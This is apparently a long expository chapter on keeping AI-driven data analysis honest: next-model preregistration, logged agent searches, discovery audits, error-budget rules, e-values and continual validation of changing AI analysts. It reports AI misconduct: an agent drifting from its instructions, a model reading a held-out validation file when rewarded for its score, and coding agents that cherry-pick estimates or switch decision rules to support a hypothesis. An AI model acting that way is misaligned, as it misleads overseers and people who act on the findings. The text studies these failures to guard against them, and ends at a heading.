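*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a way to rely less on researchers' honesty to prevent p-hacking, which means adjusting an analysis until it gives a significant result. Researchers settle their prompts and settings on current models, register them along with a rule for which future models qualify, and run the test on the first qualifying model released. They can't tune their prompts to that model because it doesn't exist yet when they register.

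An outsider has to be able to apply the rule to any new release, so it might name model families, a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. The plan also needs to cover unusable answers. In their own experiment, Thomas and colleagues reran each unusable answer once with the same settings and excluded it if the rerun failed too. They would drop any model that gave more than 50% unusable answers.

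Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two questions where they knew there was no effect. For one, models classified 100 peer reviews from 2020, before public chatbots were widely available, as written by a person or an AI. For the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and chose which day had fewer calories, though the second day was no lower on average. The researchers counted a false effect whenever a model labelled at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day in at least 53% of the pairs. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models from four companies.

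| Test | False effects on one model | Disappeared on the next model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 (74%) | 54% to 88% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 (73%) | 58% to 84% |
| Preregistered test, both tasks | 7 | 6 (86%) | 49% to 97% |

The seven cases in the last row are also included in the other two rows. They come from a plan that Thomas and colleagues registered on 25 March 2026. The first qualifying model, Grok 4.20, came out six days later.

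At these blocking rates, about a quarter of the false effects still got through, which is far too many for a result that someone will act on. Part of the reason is the low bar. A model choosing between the diaries at random would pick the second day at least 53 times out of 100 about 31% of the time, so many of the 44 false effects may have been luck, which doesn't carry over to the next model anyway. Thomas and colleagues chose a low bar to detect small manipulations. A conventional one-sided test at the 0.05 level would require 59%. Only two results in the diary experiment reached 59%, and neither did so again on the next model. The next-model rule probably works best with a strict significance level.

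A determined researcher can weaken the protection somewhat. When Thomas and colleagues simulated a researcher who registered the most successful prompt, or the one that had worked on the most models so far, the rule still blocked at least 60% of the false effects. With only one company's models, it blocked at least 50%, though this figure is based on small numbers. Waiting for a new model without registering anything does not give the same protection, because four of the six later models still gave a false effect under at least one combination, and a researcher free to search could have found it.

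The rule has few other drawbacks. When the researchers resampled the diaries so that the second day really was lower, the next model detected the effect about as often as a repeat with the same model did. The median wait for a new model was about ten days.

Testing on a new model has two limits that matter for the hospital. A badly worded definition of kidney injury could mislead the new model in the same way as the old one, particularly if accurate models tend to share errors. A test on a new model also can't confirm a claim about an old one, so a bank that wants to know whether its chatbot shows anchoring has to test that chatbot.

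### Searching with a log, then testing once

When an AI searches through data, the hospital can automate much of the record-keeping. In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, the economist Shin (2026) asked Claude Code to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one better forecast. A simple average of the forecasts is notoriously hard to beat.

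The setup needs four files: the instructions, the forecasting script, a program that scores the script on past data, and a log. The agent may edit only the script. It changes the script, runs the scoring program, keeps the change if the score improves and undoes it if not. Every attempt goes into the log, including the failures. Shin ran three separate searches, with 661 attempts in total.

The searches used data up to 2016. Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 only after the searches had ended, and then scored the three final scripts on that data.

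| Search | Forecast error compared with the simple average, during the search | On the later data |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 14% lower | 5.5% lower |
| Run 2 | 49% lower | 19% lower |
| Run 3 | 19% lower | 9% higher |

All three looked like clear improvements during the search, and Run 3 looked better than Run 1. On the later data, Run 3 did worse than taking the average. The other two were still improvements, but less than half as large as they had been during the search.

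Even these two are still only promising. The later data cover just 36 quarters, and the one-sided p-values for Runs 1 and 2 are 0.18 and 0.13, so neither would pass a confirmatory test at 0.05. Claude may also have read about the economy of 2017 to 2025 in its training data, which is why Shin calls the later test a guardrail rather than proof. And if someone now adopts Run 2 because it did best on the later data, those data have become part of the search. (Run 2 also had the best score beforehand, so Shin could have named it in advance.)

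The log also recorded how the agent drifted from its instructions. Shin had asked for a way to tune one forecasting method and told the agent not to combine it with others, but had also encouraged "more radical approaches" if it ran out of ideas. Run 2 ended up ranking the forecasters and correcting for their latest error. Most of its advantage came from that correction. Without it, the run's error on the later data was only 1% below the average. If a hospital had read only the final score and frozen the claim "this tuning method works", it would have tested a different method from the one named in the claim.

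### The Discovery Certification Protocol

A test on later data can show that a result is good, but the AI might have reached it without doing any research. In *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) propose the Discovery Certification Protocol to check whether the AI did research.

The people making the claim register the task, model, budget and scoring before the AI starts. After it finishes, an auditor uses sealed data to check whether the result beats a baseline by a useful margin. Then fresh copies of the same AI try to reach the same score. They get the starting information and every web page the original agent read, but none of its experimental results. If any copy succeeds by a valid method, the claim fails. An optional last test gives some agents true measurements and others uninformative messages, to see whether the measurements make a difference.

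Suppose 96 fresh agents try and all fail. The upper limit on the chance that the next one would succeed is

1 − 0.01^(1/96) = 4.7%,

because if the chance were higher than that, 96 failures in a row would happen less than 1% of the time. The limit is useful but not very tight. If each agent really had a 1% chance of success, 96 attempts would miss it 38% of the time.

The protocol also has a rule about error budgets, which are total error tolerances divided up in advance. In the main audits, Ning and colleagues allowed a total of 0.05, with 0.005 for each of four checks and 0.01 for each of three others. Every audit started uses up a share of a budget fixed beforehand, even if it fails or nobody finishes it. Without this rule, a company could audit one worthless discovery after another and advertise the first that passed by luck.

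In two audits with real data, one on the drag of yacht hulls and one on radar signals, all 96 fresh agents failed, so the experiments seemed necessary. But new agents that could take true measurements matched the original score in only 9 of 30 attempts for the yachts and 16 of 30 for the radar signals. A discovery can therefore pass the audit even if the same AI would usually fail to make it again. The comparison of true and uninformative messages was inconclusive in both audits. In a packing puzzle, the claim failed because a fresh agent beat the original result without its experiments.

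Ning and colleagues ran the audits themselves, and no independent authority has certified the results, as a formal certificate would require. They also changed how they classified a timeout in the radar audit, but this didn't change the verdict. An audit with 504 sessions cost about $61 in model fees, which is encouraging. However, the protocol needs a numerical score, and it relies on the scoring program and the sealed data being trustworthy.

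### Evidence that preregistration works

The best-known evidence comes from registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study before anyone has results. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

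The 96% is hard to believe. With 80% power, researchers would get positive results only 80% of the time even if every hypothesis they tested were true. Selective publication and flexible analysis probably explain much of the gap, but researchers may also choose registered reports for hypotheses they already doubt.

The evidence for preregistration is weaker when a journal hasn't promised to publish the results. When researchers matched 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that weren't preregistered, they didn't find fewer positive results or smaller effects in the preregistered studies, though these typically had larger samples. Maziarz reviews other evidence and finds it mixed. Brodeur and colleagues studied economics experiments and concluded that a sufficiently detailed analysis plan can reduce p-hacking. But van den Akker and colleagues found that about half of the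 preregistered psychology studies they examined left out at least one planned hypothesis.

Vague plans are part of the problem. Maziarz describes a Dutch clinical trial in which researchers couldn't have registered some of their decisions because they didn't notice there were alternatives. AI analysts have an advantage here because the hospital can register the finished code and run it unchanged. This locks in every choice, including those nobody noticed and any that are wrong.

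Maziarz's main objection applies even to perfect plans. Preregistration doesn't change what journals reward, and results often depend on small choices in the design. Researchers who need a novel result can register a design that is likely to produce one, which Maziarz calls pre-hacking. For example, a sponsor can enrol only the patients most likely to benefit from a drug, or compare it with a sugar pill instead of a placebo that mimics its side effects.

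This is a good argument against expecting preregistration to fix a whole field. It applies less to one hospital that registers one test and acts only on the result, because that test's false positive rate doesn't depend on what anyone hoped to find. But an AI can write 20 different, defensible plans for the same claim in an afternoon. If the hospital registers and runs all of them on separate records at the 0.01 level, a false claim has an 18% chance of passing at least once. Thomas and colleagues note that one registry, AsPredicted, blocks near-duplicate plans, but these 20 might differ enough to get through.

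The hospital can also change the incentives. Before any data arrive, it can decide how many tests a claim will get. It can then judge the people who run the AI by whether they completed and reported those tests, whatever the results.

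## Dividing a confirmatory error budget over many tests and AI versions

Testing twenty plans for one false claim at 0.01 each gives an 18% chance that at least one passes. The hospital can cut that chance to 1% by testing each plan at 0.0005, which is a twentieth of the 1% error budget.

A confirmatory error budget has to cover every test that could lead someone to act. If an AI runs the tests, the hospital also has to reserve part of the budget for new versions of the AI, because they may produce more false positives than the version it checked.

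### When the hospital knows all the tests beforehand

The Bonferroni correction divides alpha by the number of tests. This limits the family-wise error rate, the chance of at least one false positive, because the chance that at least one of several things happens can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Twenty tests at 0.0005 have at most a 0.01 chance of producing any false positives, however strongly their results are correlated. The correction also reduces power. A test with 80% power at the 0.05 level has only 41% at 0.0025, the level each of twenty tests would get from a budget of 0.05.

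The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, published in 1995, limits the false discovery rate (FDR) instead. For any p-value cutoff, multiplying the cutoff by the number of tests gives the most false positives we would expect on average. Dividing that by the number of p-values at or below the cutoff estimates the share of those results that are false positives. The procedure uses the largest cutoff at which this estimate stays within the target.

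*Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) applies several such rules to STAMPEDE, a long-running trial that adds treatments to standard care for prostate cancer and measures survival. With seven tests and a target of 5%, the Benjamini-Hochberg limit is 0.05/7 for the smallest p-value, 2 × 0.05/7 for the second smallest, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest.

| Treatment added to standard care | p-value | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
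|---|---|---|
| Abiraterone | 0.001 | 0.007 |
| Docetaxel | 0.006 | 0.014 |
| Zoledronic acid and docetaxel | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| Zoledronic acid and celecoxib | 0.130 | 0.029 |
| Radiotherapy | 0.266 | 0.036 |
| Zoledronic acid | 0.450 | 0.043 |
| Celecoxib | 0.847 | 0.050 |

Without correction, three treatments are significant at 0.05. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps abiraterone and docetaxel. It narrowly excludes the third, because including it would take a cutoff of 0.022, which gives an estimated false share of 7 × 0.022 / 3, or 5.1%. Bonferroni over seven tests, at 0.0071 each, keeps the same two. But the trial was still adding treatments, so Robertson and colleagues allowed for twenty, which lowers the Bonferroni level to 0.0025 and leaves only abiraterone.

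The family-wise rate suits decisions that a single false positive can make wrong. If a company could win approval for a drug by succeeding on any one of five outcomes, one false positive among the five could put a useless drug on the market. Most drug trials measure several outcomes, and FDA's guidance *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) covers the problems this causes.

The FDR suits a list of findings that someone will adopt together. The hospital's 9% limit for adopting findings was a limit on the FDR, so it could run Benjamini-Hochberg with a target of 9%. The guarantee holds only if the pharmacist adopts the whole list. The 9% is also an average over many lists, and a single list of two findings can only be 0%, 50% or 100% false. For small sets of tests, Robertson and colleagues suggest limiting the chance that the false share exceeds a stated figure.

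If each drug pair is a separate decision with its own consequences, the hospital may not need either correction. An alpha based on the harm from errors and the share of true hypotheses already accounts for the full harm of every false positive, and testing nineteen other pairs doesn't make a mistake about one pair more harmful.

### When tests arrive one at a time

Benjamini-Hochberg needs all the p-values at once. The first three results from STAMPEDE were for zoledronic acid, docetaxel and the two together. If the doctors had applied the procedure to those three, the combination would have passed, with a p-value of 0.022 against a limit of 0.033. It fails when all seven results are included. By the time all seven were in, doctors might have been prescribing the combination for years. A hospital whose AI promotes a new lead every few days has the same problem.

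One solution is to fix each test's share in advance so that the shares never add up to more than the budget, however many tests there are. The hospital could spend half of its 0.05 on the first test, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on. Statisticians call this alpha-spending. It limits the family-wise error rate, but the tenth test would get a level of about 0.00005, and later tests would have almost no power.

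Alpha-investing, which Foster and Stine proposed in 2008, lets the hospital regain some of its error budget. Each test uses part of the remaining budget, and each discovery adds to it. A family-wise limit would not allow this, but an FDR limit can, because it restricts the share of findings that are false, and the number of false findings can grow with the list without raising that share.

*Online error control for platform trials* (2022) describes LORD, an early rule of this kind, whose name stands for "Levels based On Recent Discovery". Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, builds it into a system for AI researchers. The FDR target is 0.05. In the paper's first example, the AI starts with a budget of 0.005 and earns 0.045 for each discovery. It spends each of these amounts gradually, on a fixed schedule: 5.35% on the next test, 1.16% on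 the one after, then 0.99%, 0.82%, 0.70% and so on. If γ(k) is the share for the kth test after an amount arrives, the level for test t is

0.005 × γ(t) + 0.045 × [sum of γ(t − s) over all earlier discoveries s].

Sargsyan traces the rule through five attempts to improve a program that classifies wines, with p-values chosen for illustration.

| Test | Proposed improvement | p-value | LORD level | Result |
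|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A different kernel (how the program compares wines) | 0.00009 | 0.00027 | Discovery |
| 2 | Putting all measurements on one scale | 0.048 | 0.00247 | Not significant |
| 3 | Tuning a penalty on complex models | 0.00001 | 0.00057 | Discovery |
| 4 | A polynomial kernel | 0.325 | 0.00290 | Not significant |
| 5 | Using fewer measurements | 0.138 | 0.00093 | Not significant |

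The first test's level is 5.35% of the starting budget of 0.005, or 0.00027, and the test passes. The second test's level is 1.16% of the starting budget plus 5.35% of the 0.045 added when the first test passed, or 0.00006 + 0.00241 = 0.00247. Its p-value of 0.048 would have passed an ordinary test at 0.05 but is about twenty times too high here. If the first test had failed, the second test's level would have been only 0.00006. The third test's level falls to 0.00057 because the first discovery contributes less after two tests. The third test still passes, and this new discovery raises the level for the fourth.

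Sargsyan then simulated 2,000 hypotheses, 10% of them true, and averaged over 100 runs. Testing everything at 0.05 gave an FDR of 41% and found 64% of the real effects. LORD gave an FDR of 1.1% and found 29%. The Benjamini-Hochberg and Bonferroni rows in the table below were calculated from the same assumptions, not simulated.

| Rule | Real effects found, out of 200 | False findings | FDR |
|---|---|---|---|
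| 0.05 for every test | 128 | 90 | 41% |
| LORD | 58 | fewer than 1 | 1.1% |
| Benjamini-Hochberg, after all 2,000 tests | 79 | 4 | 4.5% |
| Bonferroni | 41 | almost none | 0.1% |

LORD used barely a fifth of the error it was allowed, and the hospital would miss effects because of that caution. If the hospital can wait until all the results are in, Benjamini-Hochberg finds about a third more. If it can't wait, newer rules can do better than LORD. On 172,328 tests from a database of mouse genetics, Robertson and colleagues got 795 findings with alpha-spending, 8,517 with an improved version of LORD and 12,907 with Benjamini-Hochberg. They got 14,268 with SAFFRON, a rule that estimates how many of the hypotheses are false and saves its budget accordingly. Nobody knows how many of these findings are real, so the rule with the most findings isn't necessarily the best.

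These rules are worth using only over a fairly long series of tests. On STAMPEDE's seven p-values, the improved LORD detected no effects, not even abiraterone's, while a plain Bonferroni correction over twenty tests did detect abiraterone's. A hospital that expects to confirm a dozen claims a year should probably use Bonferroni.

Bad leads can also use up the budget. After a long run of false hypotheses, so little is left that a real effect needs an extremely low p-value to pass. Robertson and colleagues call this "alpha-death". After a run of successes, the budget can grow large enough to let weak claims through. An AI could produce such a run by testing things everybody already knows, such as whether kidney injury is more common in older patients. The hospital should therefore let only promoted leads draw on the budget, test the most promising first, and add nothing to the budget for discoveries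 that nobody doubted.

### Keeping the budget and the data away from the AI's code

An AI that writes its own analysis code could run a test without counting it against the error budget. Sargsyan's system prevents this by using a program outside the AI's control to run each test and update the budget. The program also sets the test's significance level based on past discoveries and determines whether the result counts.

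That program also keeps the validation data. Before the AI writes anything, the program generates a fixed frame of code with gaps for the AI to fill in. The AI's part receives only the exploration data. When the AI has finished, the program freezes the result and tests it on records set aside for that one hypothesis. Each hypothesis needs its own records because the AI chooses its next idea after seeing how the last one did, and reusing the records would let earlier results influence later tests. The cost is that, with twenty hypotheses, each gets only a twentieth of the validation data. (*Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) proves that the FDR guarantee also survives some positive correlation between tests that are close together.)

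Giving the AI's code only one file doesn't stop it from opening another, so Sargsyan built a sandbox in which the validation file doesn't exist. To test it, Sargsyan had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 programs under each of several conditions and told it where the validation file was. With ordinary instructions, none of the programs tried to open the file. When the instructions rewarded only the validation score and told the model to load any validation data it could find, every working program tried. All of them opened the file without the sandbox, and none did inside it.

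The sandbox can't hide data that the AI can get elsewhere, such as a public dataset that comes with a software library. Sargsyan has so far tested the sandbox only on its own, and the main system doesn't use it yet.

Even a perfectly kept error budget doesn't limit false positives if the p-values are wrong. Sargsyan's system originally used a common test that repeatedly splits the same data and treats the overlapping splits as independent. When there was no effect, that test gave a false positive 37% of the time at the 0.05 level. On the real wine data, it gave three of the five proposed improvements p-values below 0.0001, low enough to pass LORD. A valid test on separate records gave those three improvements p-values between 0.125 and 1, and detected no effects. One of the three, putting the measurements on one scale, does help, so the valid test missed a real effect for lack of data. On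 a larger dataset of 6,000 points, the valid test found all three real improvements and rejected both useless ones.

### E-values, for evidence that arrives gradually

A hospital may also want to check a single test before it has the planned number of records, in case the drug pair is injuring patients. But repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value and stopping as soon as it falls below 0.05 produces too many false positives. Five evenly spaced checks raise the false positive rate from 5% to about 14%.

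E-values avoid this. An e-value is a number that is never negative and averages at most 1 if there is no effect. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains it as a bet. A bettor starts with one unit of money and bets that there is an effect, at odds that would be fair if there were none. The e-value is the amount the bettor has now.

Suppose someone suspects that De Groot's die favours the four and bets on it, starting with $1. The stake doubles whenever a four comes up and shrinks by 20% otherwise. With a fair die, the average result of a roll is (1/6) × 2 + (5/6) × 0.8 = 1, so the bettor can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. If the bettor does reach $20, we can reject the hypothesis that the die is fair at the 0.05 level, regardless of when or why the bettor stopped. In general, rejecting a hypothesis at level alpha requires the e-value, here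 the stake in dollars, to reach 1/alpha.

This freedom reduces power. Sixteen fours in 60 rolls give an ordinary p-value of 3.4%, which passes at 0.05, but the bettor would have only $3.57 and would need 18 fours to reach $20. The test loses less power when the bets more closely match the real effect, which here is the die's bias.

*Hypothesis Testing with E-values* (Ramdas and Wang, 2024) points out that e-values can also be combined across studies when the first result prompts the second. Suppose one hospital gets an e-value of 4, which is promising but inconclusive, and a second hospital follows it up and gets 5. They can multiply the two to get 20 and reject the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. P-values are difficult to combine when the second study was run only because the first looked promising. The same property makes e-values suitable for searching a language model for unwanted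 behaviour, when nobody knows beforehand how many conversations the search will take.

### AI agents that test a hypothesis in several ways

*Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses e-values to let AI agents test broad claims, such as that a certain gene regulates an immune signal. Its system, POPPER, is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who thought scientists should test theories by trying to refute them.

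In POPPER, one agent looks for something measurable that should be true if the claim is, and designs a test of it. A language model checks that the test is relevant. Another agent then writes and runs the code and reports a p-value. POPPER converts each p-value p into the e-value 0.5/√p and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier tests. It accepts the claim once the product reaches 1/alpha, which is 10 at an alpha of 0.1, or stops after a set number of tests.

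The paper's example is the claim that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal.

| Round | What the agents looked for | p-value | E-value so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Physical contact between ZAP70's protein and others involved with interleukin-2 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Activity of ZAP70 and interleukin-2 genes in the same tissues | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Genetic variants that affect both | No result | – |
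| 4 | Rare variants of ZAP70 in people with unusual immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The first test found nothing and halved the e-value, so an agent can't keep adding tests without risking a lower e-value. The final e-value is half of what the formula gives for the three completed tests, apparently because POPPER counted the failed third test as if its p-value had been 1. A claim tested only once would need a p-value of 0.0025 or lower to pass at the 0.1 level.

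The guarantee requires that, if the claim is false, every effect the agents test for is also absent. The agents must also choose each test without seeing the data it will use, so the designing agent sees only earlier results and the tables' names and descriptions. Finally, the p-values must be valid.

Huang, Jin and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of real datasets, which destroys any real effects. At a target of 0.10, the error rates on three benchmarks were 0.103, 0.082 and 0.085, with a power of about 0.6 on each. When they used Fisher's method to combine p-values instead of using e-values, the error rates were between 0.173 and 0.311. Without the relevance check, the error rates reached 0.340. Nine computational biologists who did one of the tasks had similar error rates and power, but took almost ten times as long.

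As with the vitamin D survey, the language model may have been trained on papers based on the real data and propose tests that those papers already show will succeed. The benchmark wouldn't reveal this, because the shuffled data are new to the model.

### Why the AI analyst needs a budget of its own

POPPER's error rate depends on which language model runs it, even though its formula stays the same. On the interleukin-2 benchmark, with a target of 0.10, the false positive rate was 0.082 with Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 0.780 with Claude Haiku 3.5. At those rates, POPPER would accept about 4 of 50 false claims with Sonnet and about 39 with Haiku. Haiku also had higher power, 0.835 against 0.580, so someone who looked only at how many real effects the system found would have called the switch to Haiku an improvement. Both models are old now, but hospitals will keep switching to newer ones.

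Sun, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts*, give two reasons why ordinary error control fails for such a system. An AI analyst can give different answers on the same data, because a language model chooses its words, and therefore its analyses, partly at random. Its error rate has to include that randomness. Only one run per study should count, because rerunning the analyst until it reports an effect inflates the error rate, just as trying new batches of records does.

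The analyst also changes as developers edit its instructions, add tools and replace the model, and some agents revise themselves. Developers and agents usually keep the changes that help the analyst find more effects, and these often produce more false positives.

Sun and colleagues show how three common precautions can fail:

- Checking each statistical tool separately. In one example, two tests each had an error rate near 5%. An analyst that tried the second whenever the first found nothing had an error rate of 5.87%.
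- Checking every update at the same confidence level. If each bad update has a 5% chance of slipping through, the chance that at least one does exceeds half after 14 updates. At 0.5%, it takes 139.
- Checking every update on the same stored cases. An AI could learn to answer those cases correctly and report an effect in all others. It would pass the check with an error rate of 100% on new data.

### Continual validation

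Sun and colleagues propose a procedure called continual validation. It begins with a target for each decision, such as an alpha of 0.05, and a lifetime risk, such as 0.005. The lifetime risk is the highest acceptable chance that the hospital will ever approve a version whose error rate is too high. In the worst case, such a version would report an effect every time. To leave room for that, every approved version has to meet a slightly stricter validation level:

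(0.05 − 0.005) / (1 − 0.005) = 0.0452.

Whenever someone proposes an update, the people running the validation take these steps:

1. They freeze the new version, including its model, instructions, tools and code.
2. They simulate new datasets in which there is no effect, under a range of conditions, such as different numbers of patients and dropout rates.
3. They run the new version on the datasets and count how often it reports an effect.
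4. For each set of conditions, they calculate an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate is very unlikely to exceed.
5. They approve the update only if every bound is at most 0.0452. Otherwise the old version stays in use.

Because of the bound, the number of simulations can affect whether an update passes. Suppose a first update reports a false effect in 4% of the simulated datasets. With 10,000 datasets, the upper bound is about 4.6%, so the update fails. With 40,000, the bound is about 4.3%, so the update passes.

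Each update also uses up part of the lifetime risk, whether or not it passes. Sun and colleagues reserve 0.001 of the 0.005 for checking a standard analysis, which serves as a reference, and divide the other 0.004 over all future updates. Update number r gets

6 × 0.004 / (π² × r²).

The first update gets 0.0024, the second 0.0006 and the tenth 0.000024. The sum of 1/r² over all r is π²/6, so these shares add up to at most 0.004, however many updates there are.

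This is alpha-spending again, but it does much less damage here because a stricter check on simulated data only needs more computing, whereas a stricter test on a fixed number of patient records misses more real effects. Comparing the update with the reference analysis on the same datasets reduces the computing needed. If the reference has a 4% error rate and the update never reports an effect that the reference doesn't, the first update needs 1,414 datasets for each set of conditions. The tenth has a hundredth of the first's allowance but needs only about 2,300. Without the comparison, the first update would need 28,008 for a 90% chance of passing.

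The any-path rule can avoid the expense of running a language model thousands of times. It applies if the AI can choose only among a fixed set of analyses, each with its own fixed code. The hospital validates an imaginary analyst that runs all of them and reports an effect if any one does. The real AI can't have a higher error rate than this analyst, whichever analysis it picks and whichever model it uses. The hospital can therefore replace the model or rewrite its instructions without validating again, as long as the set of analyses stays the same.

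With two analyses, the hospital could use a Bonferroni correction and run each at 0.0226, which keeps their combined error rate within 0.0452. The more analyses the AI can choose from, the stricter the threshold for each must be. This correction wouldn't have helped when Haiku replaced Sonnet in POPPER, because POPPER's agents design their own tests.

### Two analysts that kept changing

Sun and colleagues tested continual validation on two AI analysts. One decides whether a drug product is bioequivalent to a reference product, meaning that it delivers the active substance to the body in much the same way. The ratio of the two products' average exposures must lie between 0.80 and 1.25. A false positive means declaring them equivalent when they aren't. The other analyst decides whether an online shop should launch a new feature after a 14-day experiment. Claude Sonnet 5.5 acted as the developer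 of both and proposed one update in each of ten rounds. The researchers ran each approval method 20 times.

| How updates were approved | Bioequivalence: runs with a version above 0.05 | Product launches: runs with a version above 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 20 of 20 | 12 of 20 |
| Any update that improved power | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| The same stored cases every time | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
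| A list of settings checked once at the start | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Continual validation | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

Without a check, error rates reached 0.098 for bioequivalence and 0.183 for product launches. Approving whatever improved power was worse for product launches, where one version launched useless features 82% of the time. With continual validation, the highest error rates were 0.045 for bioequivalence and 0.044 for product launches. The mathematical proof is a better reason for confidence than the twenty clean runs, which are weak evidence by themselves because a method that failed 10% of the time would produce them about one time in eight.

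The researchers compared each method's power with that of an ideal developer who knew every version's true error rate and approved only valid updates that improved power. Continual validation kept 82% of the ideal power for bioequivalence and 96% for product launches. The fixed list of settings was just as safe but kept only 52% and 80%, because it couldn't approve any new decision rule Claude came up with. Stored cases did slightly better than continual validation for product launches, at 98%, because they happened to cover the conditions in which the bad updates failed, but they missed some of the bad updates for bioequivalence.

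In one of the shop's runs, Claude proposed checking the results every day, but this raised the error rate to 0.17 and validation rejected the update. Claude then designed a rule that allowed an early launch only for a very small p-value and adjusted the level on day 14 to compensate. The final version had an error rate of 0.043 and a power of 0.21, so it still missed about four in five useful features. Power can be a high percentage of the ideal and still be low if the ideal power is itself low.

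In both studies, fixed code made the calculations, and the researchers mostly tested that code directly instead of running the language model. The results are therefore little evidence of how an AI analyst that writes new code for every study would perform. To evaluate such an analyst, the hospital would have to run the whole system on every simulated dataset.

The guarantee also covers only simulated conditions. Sun and colleagues tried the approved bioequivalence versions under 690 other conditions. The error rate was at most 0.05 in at least 666 of them and reached 0.058 in the rest. All the exceptions came from two datasets, in conditions where a patient's chance of dropping out depended on their response to the drug. A hospital can reduce this risk by choosing some of the conditions to simulate at random after it freezes each update. In another experiment, this caught twelve updates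 whose error rates were too high at sample sizes the original simulations had left out, and the method still kept 79% of the ideal power.

Random conditions don't help with a problem nobody thought to simulate. If the hospital's real records have doses in the wrong unit and its simulated records don't, the analyst will pass validation and still make the mistake. The proof also assumes that the AI can't tell simulated studies from real ones.

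For some tasks nobody can simulate realistic data, so each update has to be tested on fresh real cases. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a scheme for such tasks that also freezes each update and divides the permitted error among all the updates. An update has to improve a stated objective by a useful amount without making other important abilities much worse. Because an update may raise an automated grader's scores without doing better work, the scheme compares the grader with a more trusted one each time. Lonkar has tested the statistics in a simulation but hasn't tried the scheme on a real agent.

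A validated analyst still needs an error budget shared across its tests. Continual validation at 0.05 limits the error rate of each decision, so if the analyst tests twenty harmless drug pairs independently, the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 64%. To keep that chance below 5%, the hospital has to run each test, and validate the analyst, at a level of 0.0025. False positives are then twenty times rarer, so measuring their rate with the same relative precision takes about twenty times as many simulated datasets. If validation doesn't compare the analyst with a reference analysis, the 28,008 datasets for each set of conditions would become more than half a million.

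## Checking whether an AI kept to the rules of its stage

Error budgets and validation protect the pharmacist only if the findings marked as confirmed went through the confirmatory test. In the two-stage example, 80% of the leads that pass the lenient screen are false, compared with 4.3% of those that also pass the confirmatory test. Suppose the AI skips the second test for ten leads and reports them as confirmed. About eight of them will be false, which raises the false share of the pharmacist's list to about 19%, twice the hospital's limit.

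A two-tier tolerance fails mainly when an AI finds a result under the loose limit and reports it as if it had met the strict one. This can happen even if the AI invents no numbers. It may try thirty analyses and report the best, or run the planned analysis and draw a conclusion that doesn't follow from it. The finished report can look the same as if the AI had kept to the plan.

### The same estimates with a different verdict

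In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues had two AI coding agents test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Seventy-three teams of human researchers had already tested this on the same survey data, with widely varying results. Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each did the full analysis 20 times with a neutral prompt. Every run produced a plan, an analysis script, a table of estimates and a written conclusion. The researchers then ran each agent 20 more times, adding an instruction to explore defensible approaches and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

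| | Neutral prompt | Told to select supporting results |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code: estimates that significantly support the hypothesis | 18.7% | 26.0% |
| Claude Code: runs that conclude in favour of it | 2 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Codex: estimates that significantly support the hypothesis | 23.4% | 24.7% |
| Codex: runs that conclude in favour of it | 3 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

Chance could easily explain the changes in the estimates, but not the change in Claude Code's verdicts. Even with the neutral prompt, Claude Code produced about 53 estimates per run to choose from. About three-quarters of the estimates in the full table were statistically indistinguishable from zero, but about ten per run significantly supported the hypothesis, and anyone who saw only those ten would think the evidence was strong.

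Alizadeh and colleagues mostly blame missing decision rules. With the neutral prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule, such as concluding in favour of the hypothesis if at least four of six estimates are negative with p-values below 0.05. With the other prompt, eight did, and at least ten of the 12 runs without a rule concluded in favour of the hypothesis.

That can't be the whole explanation, though. Since 18 runs concluded in favour, at least six of the eight runs with a rule must have done so, compared with none of the 11 runs with a rule under the neutral prompt. Some of the eight rules may have been looser, but the number of conclusions that quoted a rule from the plan also fell, from ten to two. One run's main specification called for a test on a combined index. The test found nothing significant, so the run switched to counting how many estimates were in the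 expected direction. An auditor who checks only that the plan contains a rule would miss such a switch.

A milder prompt had much less effect. When the researchers told the agents that they believed immigration reduces support for social policy, Claude Code's favourable verdicts rose from two to five and Codex's from three to four, increases that could be due to chance. *Reporting Under Pressure* (2026) makes a related distinction between factual sycophancy, where a language model changes the facts in a statistical report to please the user, and tonal sycophancy, where it changes the tone.

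### Why a refusal to cheat proves little

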